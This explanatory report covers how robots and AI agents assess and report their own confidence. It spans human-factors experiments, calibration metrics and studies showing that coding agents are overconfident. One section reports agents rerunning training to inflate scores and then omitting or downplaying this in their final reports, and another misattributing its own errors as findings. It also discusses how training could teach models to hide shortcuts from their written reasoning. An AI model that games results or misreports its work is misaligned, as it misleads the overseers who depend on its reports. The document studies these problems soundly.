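A failure description can still help people prepare. Someone who knows the robot may drop a vase can stand ready to catch it. However, the study measured what people thought of the information. Its "estimates" were also the robots' real success rates, so they were more accurate than a robot's own forecast would usually be.

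People dislike having no feedback during a task. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people tried several ways of controlling a robot that shelved and sorted objects. Only 12% preferred either of the two versions without feedback. This preference does not show that the feedback improved their work.

A display that changes constantly can be unreadable. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a prototype head-mounted display for pilots whose aircraft flies itself in a dogfight. It shows the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds and whether the aircraft is on the offensive or the defensive. The software reassessed the fight many times a second, so Taylor concluded that designers must slow the changes to a speed people can follow. Some pilots wanted to see the offensive/defensive indicator only when they were on the defensive.

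Alternatively, the machine can alert the operator only when the forecast changes enough to matter, for instance after a surprise-triggered reassessment. If alerts trigger at the break-even chance of 89%, a forecast that moves between 88% and 90% would set off repeated alerts. Designers can prevent this with two thresholds, such as an alert below 85% that clears only above 93%. But then a dispatcher gets no alert at 87%, when the truck should already stay at home.

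### Cues for operators who trust too much

An operator may see a figure and still not act on it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, propose watching what the operator does and intervening only when it looks like a mistake. They compare the machine's chance of success with the operator's:

- Over-trust: the operator leaves the task to the machine, although the operator would do it better.
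- Under-trust: the operator does the task by hand, although the machine would do it better.

They tested the first case with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either chose automatic inspection or examined the photograph themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its accuracy dropped to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. Participants had read that people get about 75% right, and an on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

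The software gave a cue if a participant chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, an animated drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Cue | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
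|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Animated drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, participants did not significantly change their behaviour, even though the indicator showed the drop in reliability. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study, however, benefited from a continuous trend display. One possible reason for the difference is that the pilots could feel the aircraft responding badly, while the drone's users never learned whether an inspection was right.

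The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but they are about as large as the change in behaviour would predict. Manual inspections in the storm were right about 86% of the time, and automatic inspections 50%. Combined with each group's behaviour, these rates predict an accuracy of 73% with the message and 58% without a cue, close to the observed figures. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

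The analysis excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they did not inspect enough checkpoints in time. The experiment did not test under-trust. The method also depends on knowing how good the operator is. The experimenters could design photographs that people would judge well, but software on a real drone would have to estimate each operator's skill, and might warn poor inspectors against using a machine that inspects better than they do.

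### A machine that decides when to ask for help

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, describe an image classifier that asks a person for help. The system has three parts:

1. A neural network estimates whether the classifier's label is correct.
2. A second network predicts the person's trust from the classifier's accuracy, its confidence and whether the person has gone along with earlier requests.
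3. A decision rule combines this information to determine whether to ask.

Sixteen employees of HRL Laboratories, which built the system, took part in two rounds of eight. Each person did two sessions, with 50 photographs of animals and vehicles in each. They had five seconds to decide whether to label each photograph themselves. During that time they saw the machine's request for help, or a statement that it needed none, but not the confidence figure. In one session the machine used the trained confidence estimate. In the other it used the probability that the classifier gave to its own label, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time.

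| First round, average per session | Trained confidence estimate | Classifier's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that people needlessly replaced | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Wrong labels that people let through | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Accuracy of person and machine together | 95% | 90% |

Reported trust was about 34% higher with the trained estimate in the first round and 52% higher in the second. The gains in accuracy are better evidence, because they show that people stepped in at the right times. But because the study compared two confidence estimates, it doesn't show that predicting trust helped, or that a machine that asks for help does better than one that only displays its confidence. Participants could also recognise a horse or a ship for themselves, which made their help unusually reliable.

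In the first round, the machine asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50% and did not depend on predicted trust. The threshold fell by five points whenever the person ignored a request and rose by five whenever the person stepped in without one. This reduces unwanted requests, but if an inattentive operator ignored six in a row, the threshold would fall to 20% and the machine would stop asking about images on which it was only 30% confident. By contrast, Okamura and Yamada's method gives more warnings to someone who relies on the machine too much. The second round replaced the threshold with a network that predicted whether the person would help, but such a network could also learn not to ask people who rarely help.

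### Asking "can you do this?"

An operator could also question the machine. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated such a dialogue with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Before the task, a person asked whether the robot knew how to dance, how it would do it and how likely it was to succeed. The robot listed seven movements and gave a probability of 0.9. The person then paused the dance and asked for the current, previous and next steps. Afterwards, the robot gave an updated probability of 0.91667.

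The robot looks up the success rate stored for each action. For an action it has never tried, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps, assuming 0.5 for any basic movement without a record. A new dance made of seven untried movements would therefore get a probability of less than 1%. The updated figure after the successful dance is consistent with counting the original 0.9 as five earlier attempts: (5 × 0.9 + 1) / 6 = 0.91667.

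The robot in the demonstration gives the probability for the whole dance even when someone asks halfway through. If all seven steps are equally reliable, the figure should have risen to about 94% by the fourth step. The stored rates also don't account for the surroundings, so the robot would report the same probability on an icy floor. Frasca and colleagues planned to add simulations that would let the robot answer hypothetical questions. For the dispatcher, the most useful question would be "What if the bridge is closed?"

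Dialogue works only if the operator thinks to ask questions. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, most people did not open a table that was one click away. It would be safer to keep the main assumption on the screen and give the details when the operator asks.

### Practice, expertise and time pressure

Practice with feedback can help people use unfamiliar displays. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made choices using graphs of uncertain bus arrival times, and their results improved with practice. In another set of experiments, practice with one display made people faster at a different task but not more accurate. An untrained group may therefore do poorly with a new graphic because they are inexperienced.

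Designers can't rely on operators to judge how much help they need. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices' average confidence in their interventions was 7.0, close to the experts' 6.8, while people with intermediate experience averaged 4.2. But the novices' interventions were worse than those of experienced people, and in some scenarios worse than leaving the robot alone. These ratings come from only 19 people. Numeracy also matters. Wintle and colleagues found that more numerate participants agreed more closely with the official ranges.

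Marusich and colleagues also recommend asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice. According to Markus and colleagues, earlier studies of such techniques found less over-reliance, but participants had to think harder and enjoyed the work less. A dispatcher has time for this before departure, but an operator with five seconds to respond probably doesn't. A single request or warning that names the action to take may work better for that operator. The help-asking experiment used a five-second limit throughout, so it doesn't show how time pressure changes the best format.

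### Design choices, from strongest to weakest evidence

| Choice | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put a number beside any verbal label | Large randomised experiment (Wintle and colleagues) | Measured understanding, not decisions |
| Keep the figure current while the operator can still act | Fewer stalls among pilots (McGuirl and Sarter) | Small groups; a constant indicator did not help the drone's users |
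| Warn over-reliant operators in words | Large change in behaviour (Okamura and Yamada) | Gain in accuracy not significant |
| Base requests for help on a trained confidence estimate | Fewer errors of both kinds (Warmsley and colleagues) | 16 employees of the developer |
| Use frequencies instead of percentages | Reliance followed confidence in one small experiment | Format and numbers changed together |
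| Use colours instead of numbers | Mixed results (Markus and colleagues) | Only two emails with a wrong first choice |
| Score each part separately | No gain in accuracy (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Tested reasoning steps, not confidence factors |
| Slow down rapid changes on the display | Expert opinion from building a prototype (Taylor) | No experiment |
| Match the display to the operator's personality | Expert opinion (Marusich and colleagues) | Related studies only |
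| Let the operator question the machine | One demonstration (Frasca and colleagues) | No user study |
| Report only the lowest factor | Expert opinion (Israelsen and colleagues) | No test on operators |

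## Do language models and AI agents report their confidence and assumptions reliably?

The delivery truck's software can simulate a trip before departure. A language model, a program that generates text one piece at a time, usually has no similar way to simulate the tasks people give it, but it will still give a confidence figure, reasons and a list of assumptions if asked. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can search files, run programs and work on a task for minutes or hours. In recent studies, agents mostly overestimated their chances of success, and some of their written accounts left out the real source of a result.

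### Four ways to get a figure

Developers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, developers read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 1. If the original probabilities are 0.30, 0.09, 0.42 and 0.09, the model's confidence in C is 0.42 / 0.90, or about 47%. For an open question, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".

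Agreement among repeated answers requires no access to the model's internals. The developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answers match. Since the wording varies, Kuhn and colleagues proposed grouping answers by meaning. If *p* is the share of answers with a given meaning, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the bridge is open, and 0.61 if three of them mean it is closed. Entropy measures how consistent the answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. It can also be consistent when no right answer exists. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older model, which may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10.

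A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, and the answer can reflect whatever is in the conversation, including files and test results. But the percentage is generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities or how often the model is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which stated percentages were less accurate than token probabilities.

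The fourth method is to train a separate predictor on the model's past successes and failures. The predictor might use the question, the answer or the model's internal activity, which Azaria and Mitchell found could be used to distinguish true statements from false ones. This method needs a large set of checked cases, and the predictor may be unreliable on tasks unlike them.

Two of these methods are hard to apply to long tasks. Suppose an agent writes 300 tokens of code and gives each one a probability of 99%. The probability of the whole text is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is the chance of producing exactly that text, not the chance that the code works, since many other versions would work too. Repeating the task to look for agreement can take hours, and the developer then has to decide whether two different programs count as the same answer. The studies of agents described below rely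 mainly on stated percentages.

### What users can tell from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the results about human readers are more likely to hold.

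The researchers recorded the model's confidence from its token probabilities, then had it explain its most likely answer, however low that confidence was. In the paper's illustration, a model with 46% confidence in a wrong answer produces an explanation that leaves a reader 95% sure of that answer. In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the question, answer and explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

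| Model and questions | Token probabilities | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These scores show how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.75 means a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The models therefore had useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

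In a second experiment, 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions. An operator who finds a detailed report more convincing than a brief one may be responding to its length.

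Participants responded to "I am not sure" and "I am sure" as intended. Steyvers and colleagues therefore selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability. In that subset, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They rarely had a better answer of their own. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

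### Asking an agent whether it will succeed

A company that delegates programming to an agent needs the probability that the whole job will work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define this as:

*P*(an agent built on model *M* succeeds at task *t* | *I*)

Here *I* is the information set, which grows as the work proceeds. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of realistic programming problems. A typical task required changes to about 107 lines in four files. For each task, the same model that did the work also estimated the chance of success:

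- before the work, from the task description and the existing code
- during the work, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps
- after the work, when a fresh copy of the model reviewed the finished change, or patch.

| Model | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
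| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Gemini's average estimate before starting was 99%. All three models became less confident as they worked, but a new copy of each model was much more confident when shown the finished patch. For Claude, the average rose from 17% to 61%. An operator comparing two estimates would therefore need to know when and how each was obtained.

The fall in confidence during the work was not a useful warning of failure. Average confidence on tasks that eventually succeeded stayed within five points of confidence on those that failed. Claude's estimates fell further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). A supervisor who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have interrupted successful and failing runs at similar rates.

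Seeing the finished patch did not help much either. Discrimination scores were 0.51 to 0.58 after the work and 0.53 to 0.64 before it, when the model had less information. All three models scored lower after the work, though the differences are not statistically significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, with a note that the agent might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

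The reviewers could read the code but not run it. This is an important limit because a human programmer would normally test a patch before judging it, and agents that can do so may judge their work better. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) gives some support for this. It tested eight models on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts on objects around it. The models expected near-complete success at the start, but lowered their forecasts during the task and were more accurate at the end. These results may differ from those for code because an agent can often see whether an object is in the right place, while a mistake in code may be invisible until the program runs.

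Average confidence still exceeded accuracy for all eight models. Judgements of how much of the task was complete also became more biased as the work went on. Early in a task, "nothing finished yet" is usually correct. Later, the agent has to verify each new result and check that the earlier ones still hold, since a robot laying a table may knock over the first glass while placing the last.

Developers have released stronger models since Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, so the success rates in the table are out of date, but operators still need to know which results to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six recent models attempted tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Better performance can reduce overconfidence without helping operators find the faulty results,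 because a model that gives every task the same confidence figure can still be well calibrated.

### Searching for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In one case, a standard reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch that later failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs first found that a later function would remove the information the patch added to the output, and gave it 25%.

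Across all tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. Searching for bugs cost 52 cents per task, versus 23 cents for a standard review.

Suppose a company accepts every patch with an estimate of at least 70%. The three models' average success rate was 28%, so about 72 of every 100 patches were wrong. The models gave estimates of at least 70% to 72% of the wrong patches in the standard review and 45% in the bug search. Out of every 100 patches, the company would therefore accept about 52 wrong ones using the standard review and 32 using the bug search. The bug search is a real improvement, but its estimates are still not reliable enough to justify accepting patches automatically.

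For GPT, the bug search lowered estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for faulty ones, so it did little to help the reviewer tell them apart. Platt calibration, the rescaling method mentioned earlier, reduced GPT's average gap to 1 point. That gap is probably unrealistically small, because with 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves a 35% success rate by about five points. The researchers may have fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks. Even a perfect correction would leave GPT's estimates close to 35% for almost every patch, because the original estimates barely distinguished working patches from faulty ones.

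The other models' results are more promising. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on faulty patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Second opinions from similar models

Asking several models is a weak safeguard because they can make the same errors. An operator who treats three confident forecasts as independent evidence makes the same mistake as the dispatcher who counts one set of sensor readings twice. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-search instructions, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

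A model may also favour its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own output and could be more biased.

This bias only partly explains why agents overestimate their chances. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than those from another company's model. Some of that gap was justified, since GPT's patches succeeded 8 to 13 points more often. Gemini, however, rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident whichever patches they assessed, so using a different company's model as the reviewer would remove this bias but leave a larger source of error.

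### Overconfident about tasks, too modest about ability

Current models can also underestimate their own abilities. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, and Haiku 5.5, its smallest current one, gave similar estimates. The models also didn't reliably identify which version they were.

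Variengien then let the models search the web and write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date. These were quick experiments, but they suggest that models base their self-descriptions partly on text about older AI systems.

A model can underrate itself relative to other models and still overrate its chance of fixing a particular bug. Because the errors run in both directions, a uniform correction, such as subtracting 30 points from every figure a model gives, would not work. A developer could instead add the agent's record on similar tasks, which the model has no memory of, to the confidence report.

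### Questions that agents don't ask

A coding agent's estimate of success can be accurate for whether its code works as intended but too high for whether the code does what the user wanted. Suppose the delivery company tells an agent to refund customers whose doughnuts arrive late. The instruction doesn't specify whether one minute counts as late, whether the refund includes the delivery fee, or whether a stolen cargo that never arrives qualifies. If each of the agent's three guesses independently has an 80% chance of matching what the company wants, all three match only 51% of the time. The agent might correctly report a 95% chance that its code does what the agent intended, while the chance that it does what the company wanted is about 49%.

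An agent could avoid this by asking, or at least listing its guesses. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* argues that the usual calibration scores, which researchers developed for classifiers, don't measure these decisions about when to act, check or seek help. An agent that reports 60% confidence and asks a good question may be more useful than one that accurately reports 49% and issues the wrong refunds.

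When developers let the model decide whether to ask a question, it often fails to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) makes this criticism of two existing methods and warns that later work may build on the unnoticed mistake and make it harder to correct. Asking about everything would not solve the problem, because agents also raise questions that are irrelevant or already answered in the instructions. CONTRA looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does. In the refund example, that includes a question about the delivery fee but not one about a variable's name.

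CONTRA's tests used agents built on GPT-5.5, GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their main score, F1, combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of necessary questions that it asked. An agent that asks two of four necessary questions and one redundant one scores 67% and 50% on these measures, which gives an F1 of 0.57. For all four agents, CONTRA had the highest F1 of the methods compared, so how a developer organises the search for questions matters even with capable models.

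Another design, described in *Curiosity by Design* (2025), uses a separately trained classifier, rather than the model that writes the code, to first judge whether a request is clear enough. If it isn't, a second model writes the questions. This may catch a vague request, but it can't catch a choice that becomes apparent only halfway through the work, such as what to do about the stolen doughnuts.

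Tests of whether agents ask for clarification usually tell them to ask. *ClarEval* (2026) removes information from clear programming problems, for example by keeping the goal and deleting the logic, and instructs the agent to ask about anything ambiguous or missing. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives agents incomplete requirements for a new piece of software and requires them to clarify critical details, such as the expected inputs and outputs. An agent that does well under these instructions may still guess without saying so when a user forgets to tell it to ask.

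SWE-Clar distinguishes misunderstanding the requirements from writing faulty code, two failures that a user could easily confuse. After the questions end, one test measures how well the agent can answer questions about the requirements, and another measures whether its software works. An agent that understood the refund policy but wrote faulty code would do badly only on the second test.

In SWE-Clar, one program plays the client and another checks the client's replies for accuracy, so the test can't show whether a human client would notice an assumption that the agent left out. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study could barely tell right answers from wrong ones even when they could read the explanation, which suggests that a human client might miss such an assumption.

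### Is the stated basis the real one?

An agent can report a result accurately but be wrong about its cause. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. The agent set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. At that failure rate, a model that gets 80% of its completed runs right would score 62% if missing answers counted as errors. A reader who saw only the conclusion would blame the model. To find the mistake, the reader would need to know the limit and how many runs had reached it.

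Other reports omit information the agent had used. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way to train a language model. Both agents struggled and reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. If a method has no effect and its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average.

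In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). But its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them. Both reports described the supposed invention in detail and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind it. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

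They noticed the problem because they examined the agents' work as well as the reports. An operator who read only the final report would have come away with a detailed but misleading explanation of the improvement. A log kept by separate software is a safer source than the agent's own summary for facts such as the number of attempts, the files the agent opened and the tests it ran.

Written reasoning is useful for oversight only while it reflects what the model does, and training could weaken that connection. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts and penalises it whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. A developer who counts only the mentions would see the same improvement either way. In Epoch's transcripts, the phrase about fishing for checkpoints was among the clearest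 evidence of what Fable 5 had done, and a penalty like this could eliminate such evidence.

Training on user ratings could also make a model's lists of assumptions less reliable. If users give lower ratings to answers that admit to unchecked assumptions, a model trained on those ratings may learn to leave the assumptions out while still making them.

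## How can a machine's self-assessment be tested, and what do rules require?

A confidence report can be wrong about the chance of success, wrong about where its figure came from, or no help to the person who reads it. Each problem needs its own test:

- Do the figures match the results? Engineers compare forecasts with outcomes over many runs.
- Did the stated information and assumptions produce the figure? Engineers change them and check whether the figure moves.
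- Do operators decide better with the report? Researchers compare people who have it with people who don't.

A report can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the census experiment described earlier, for example, the confidence figures were well calibrated, but showing them did not significantly improve participants' answers.

### Comparing figures with results

To measure calibration error, engineers group past forecasts by similar stated confidence. For each group, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of runs that succeeded. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

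The Brier score uses individual runs instead:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the delivery truck makes five runs on easy roads, of which four succeed, and five on hard roads, of which two succeed. Three versions of its software forecast the same ten runs:

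| Software | Forecast on easy roads | Forecast on hard roads | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 95% | 55% | 15 points | 0.22 |

For software B, each of the four successes on easy roads adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the failure adds 0.64. On hard roads, the two successes add 0.36 each and the three failures add 0.16 each. The total is 2.0, an average of 0.20 over the ten runs.

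Software A always reports the truck's average success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling an easy run from a hard one. Software C is overconfident on every run and still gets a better Brier score than A, because its figures separate the two kinds of road. The score combines both qualities:

Brier score = squared calibration gap − spread between groups + variability of outcomes

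The spread is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall rate, which is 0.2² = 0.04 here. The variability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, regardless of what the software forecasts. For software C, the sum is 0.0225 − 0.04 + 0.24, or about 0.22.

The variability term makes Brier scores from different routes hard to compare. On a route where 95% of runs succeed, software that always reports 95% scores 0.0475, far better than B's 0.20, although the constant figure doesn't help with any single run. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score for checking forecasts, partly because a machine can't improve its expected score by hedging. They also warn that it doesn't measure how well the machine does the task. A truck that always fails and always forecasts a 0% chance of success gets a perfect score.

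The outcome assessment is not a probability, so a tester has to convert it to one before calculating a Brier score. The conversion is exact for the Omega ratio, but the original formula has no fixed conversion. With the original formula, a poor Brier score could therefore reflect a bad forecast or a bad conversion.

Small samples can make well-calibrated software look bad, and testers have even less data when operators act on the forecasts. If the dispatcher cancels every run with a forecast below 89%, nobody learns how often a forecast of 70% would have come true. The company could make some of those runs without cargo, or simulate them, but a simulation may contain the same mistakes as the forecast.

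DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme asked its researchers for four kinds of measurement, which Israelsen and colleagues list:

- coverage: does the assessment capture everything that influences competency?
- correctness: is the effect of each influence known?
- fidelity: are the predicted levels of competency accurate?
- reliability: does the machine maintain the level it stated?

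The Brier score measures only fidelity. DARPA wanted these measurements for machines that did not use their self-assessments to improve performance, because a truck that forecast trouble and then changed its route could make its own forecast wrong.

### Checking the stated basis

Suppose the report on a dispatcher's screen reads "90%, assuming the river bridge is open; if closed, 10%". An engineer can mark the bridge as closed in the software's map and run the assessment again. If the figure stays at 90%, the assessment did not depend on the bridge, and the report is wrong.

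The engineer should also change things that the report leaves out. If adding 50 kg of cargo lowers the forecast from 90% to 40%, the report has omitted an important assumption. As with the two bridges described earlier, some omissions appear only when several things change at once. The engineer can use a separate log to confirm how old the sensor data was. These checks matter even more for a language model, because it can write a plausible list of assumptions that had no influence on its answer.

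Designers can make the stated basis easier to check by having the planner work directly from what the operator sees. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes LIMP, a system that translates a request in everyday language into explicit constraints and a map of the relevant objects. The planner uses this interpretation to work out the robot's movements. A person can inspect the interpretation for mistakes but may still miss them.

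Neither approach can establish that an assumption is true. For example, the software may depend on the bridge exactly as stated even though the bridge has collapsed.

Tests with operators should include cases in which the machine's information is wrong, because the operator is there to catch those cases. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), a summary of a workshop for the US Army, gives an example from Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology. When people better understood the information behind an automated suggestion, they trusted the AI less but were better at recognising its mistakes.

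### When conditions change

A calibration test measures calibration for the mix of conditions during the test. Suppose the truck reports 80% confidence in all weather, but succeeds on 90% of dry nights and 50% of wet ones. If engineers test it when one night in four is wet, it succeeds 80% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. In a season when half the nights are wet, its success rate drops to 70%, and in a week of constant rain it drops to 50%. The truck handles rain as well as it did during the test, but wet nights, when 80% is too high, are now more common.

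Engineers can report calibration separately for different conditions, such as wet and dry nights, but only if those conditions occurred during the test and someone recorded them.

Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error margins to any predictor, offers a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee also depends on stable conditions. For the truck's arrival time, it works like this:

1. Engineers take a set of completed trips that they did not use to build the predictor.
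2. They record how far each predicted arrival time was from the real one.
3. They find the margin that covers 95% of those errors, say 12 minutes.
4. On a new trip, the truck reports its predicted time plus or minus 12 minutes.

About 95% of new trips should then end within the stated range. At the Army workshop, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out two weaknesses. The 95% is an average over all trips, so the range can be wrong much more often for a small group of them. If 4% of trips cross a mountain pass, the range could be wrong on every one of those trips and still be right 95% of the time overall. The 95% also holds only if new trips come from the same distribution as the old ones, which would no longer be true after a flood or with a new road network.

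Engineers can calibrate each group separately, but groups overlap, since a trip can be both mountainous and wet. Roth presented an algorithm that handles overlapping groups and adjusts as results come in, even if conditions change unexpectedly. Its coverage approaches the target over a long series of predictions. This is useful to a company that makes thousands of deliveries, but it doesn't guarantee coverage over a short period, such as the first night of a flood.

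*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes a failure detector called SAFE. It monitors the internal activity of a robot's control model and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. The method limits how often it wrongly flags a successful run, but that limit can fail on tasks that were not in the calibration data. The limit also covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure.

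Using the forecasts to choose between options can also spoil their calibration. Suppose ten routes each have a 70% chance of success, and the software's forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest forecast will average about 78%. If the truck always takes the route with the highest forecast, the software will look overconfident by about 8 points, even though its forecasts are right on average across all ten.

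### When the plan and the assessment share a model

Suppose the truck's map shows a bridge that the city demolished last month. The solver plans a route across it, and the simulated truck crosses successfully. Running more simulations makes the forecast more precise but doesn't correct the map. A forecast of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 simulated runs and 0.3 percentage points with 10,000.

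Israelsen and colleagues distinguish a machine's perceived competency from its actual competency. They compare the gap between the two to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate their ability, partly because they know too little to recognise their mistakes.

Their five-factor framework has two protections against this. An outside evaluator sets the competency standard, so the machine can't lower it to get a better score. The factors also provide checks on one another. For example, a low score for model validity would cast doubt on solver quality and outcome assessment, even if those scored well. But Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that these protections are limited because most of the data still comes from the machine's own version of the task. Model validity would be the most important check for the demolished bridge, but existing tests of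 it, such as the surprise index, compare the model's predictions with real observations, so they may not reveal the missing bridge until the truck reaches the river. A machine might also exploit loopholes in its reward function if the evaluator bases the competency standard only on those rewards.

Learned control models have a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues explain that scores taken from a robot's own control model measure whether a movement looks reliable or familiar to that model, not whether the task succeeded. A familiar-looking failure can therefore score highly. For example, if a robot has often closed its gripper just beside a cup, another near miss may get a high score.

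Comparing predictions with observations is a partial remedy. Quartey's skill-learning method, PACTS, generates a robot's movements together with a prediction of their effects, such as "the cup is in the gripper". A separate camera or a weight sensor could then check whether the effect occurred. This check can reveal an error only after the movement, so it's more useful for stopping a task early than for deciding whether to begin it.

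### Independent checkers

A checker that doesn't use the planner's model can catch mistakes that the planner can't. Wan and colleagues reviewed about 150 checkers, which they call verifiers, and compared their availability and credibility. Availability is higher when a judgement takes few resources, comes early in the task and can be repeated often. Credibility is how much a high score reveals about the task itself.

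| Source of the judgement | Availability | Credibility | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Low: costs time and effort | Closest to what the user wants, but people can be inconsistent | The customer inspects the doughnuts |
| A fixed rule or formal proof | High once the necessary measurements exist | Strong if the rule, measurements and assumptions fit the task | A program checks the truck's position at 11 p.m. |
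| A trained model | High | Depends on how well its training fits the new case | Software judges photographs of the cargo |
| The machine's own internal signals | Highest | Indirect: describes the machine's model | The planner measures its own uncertainty |

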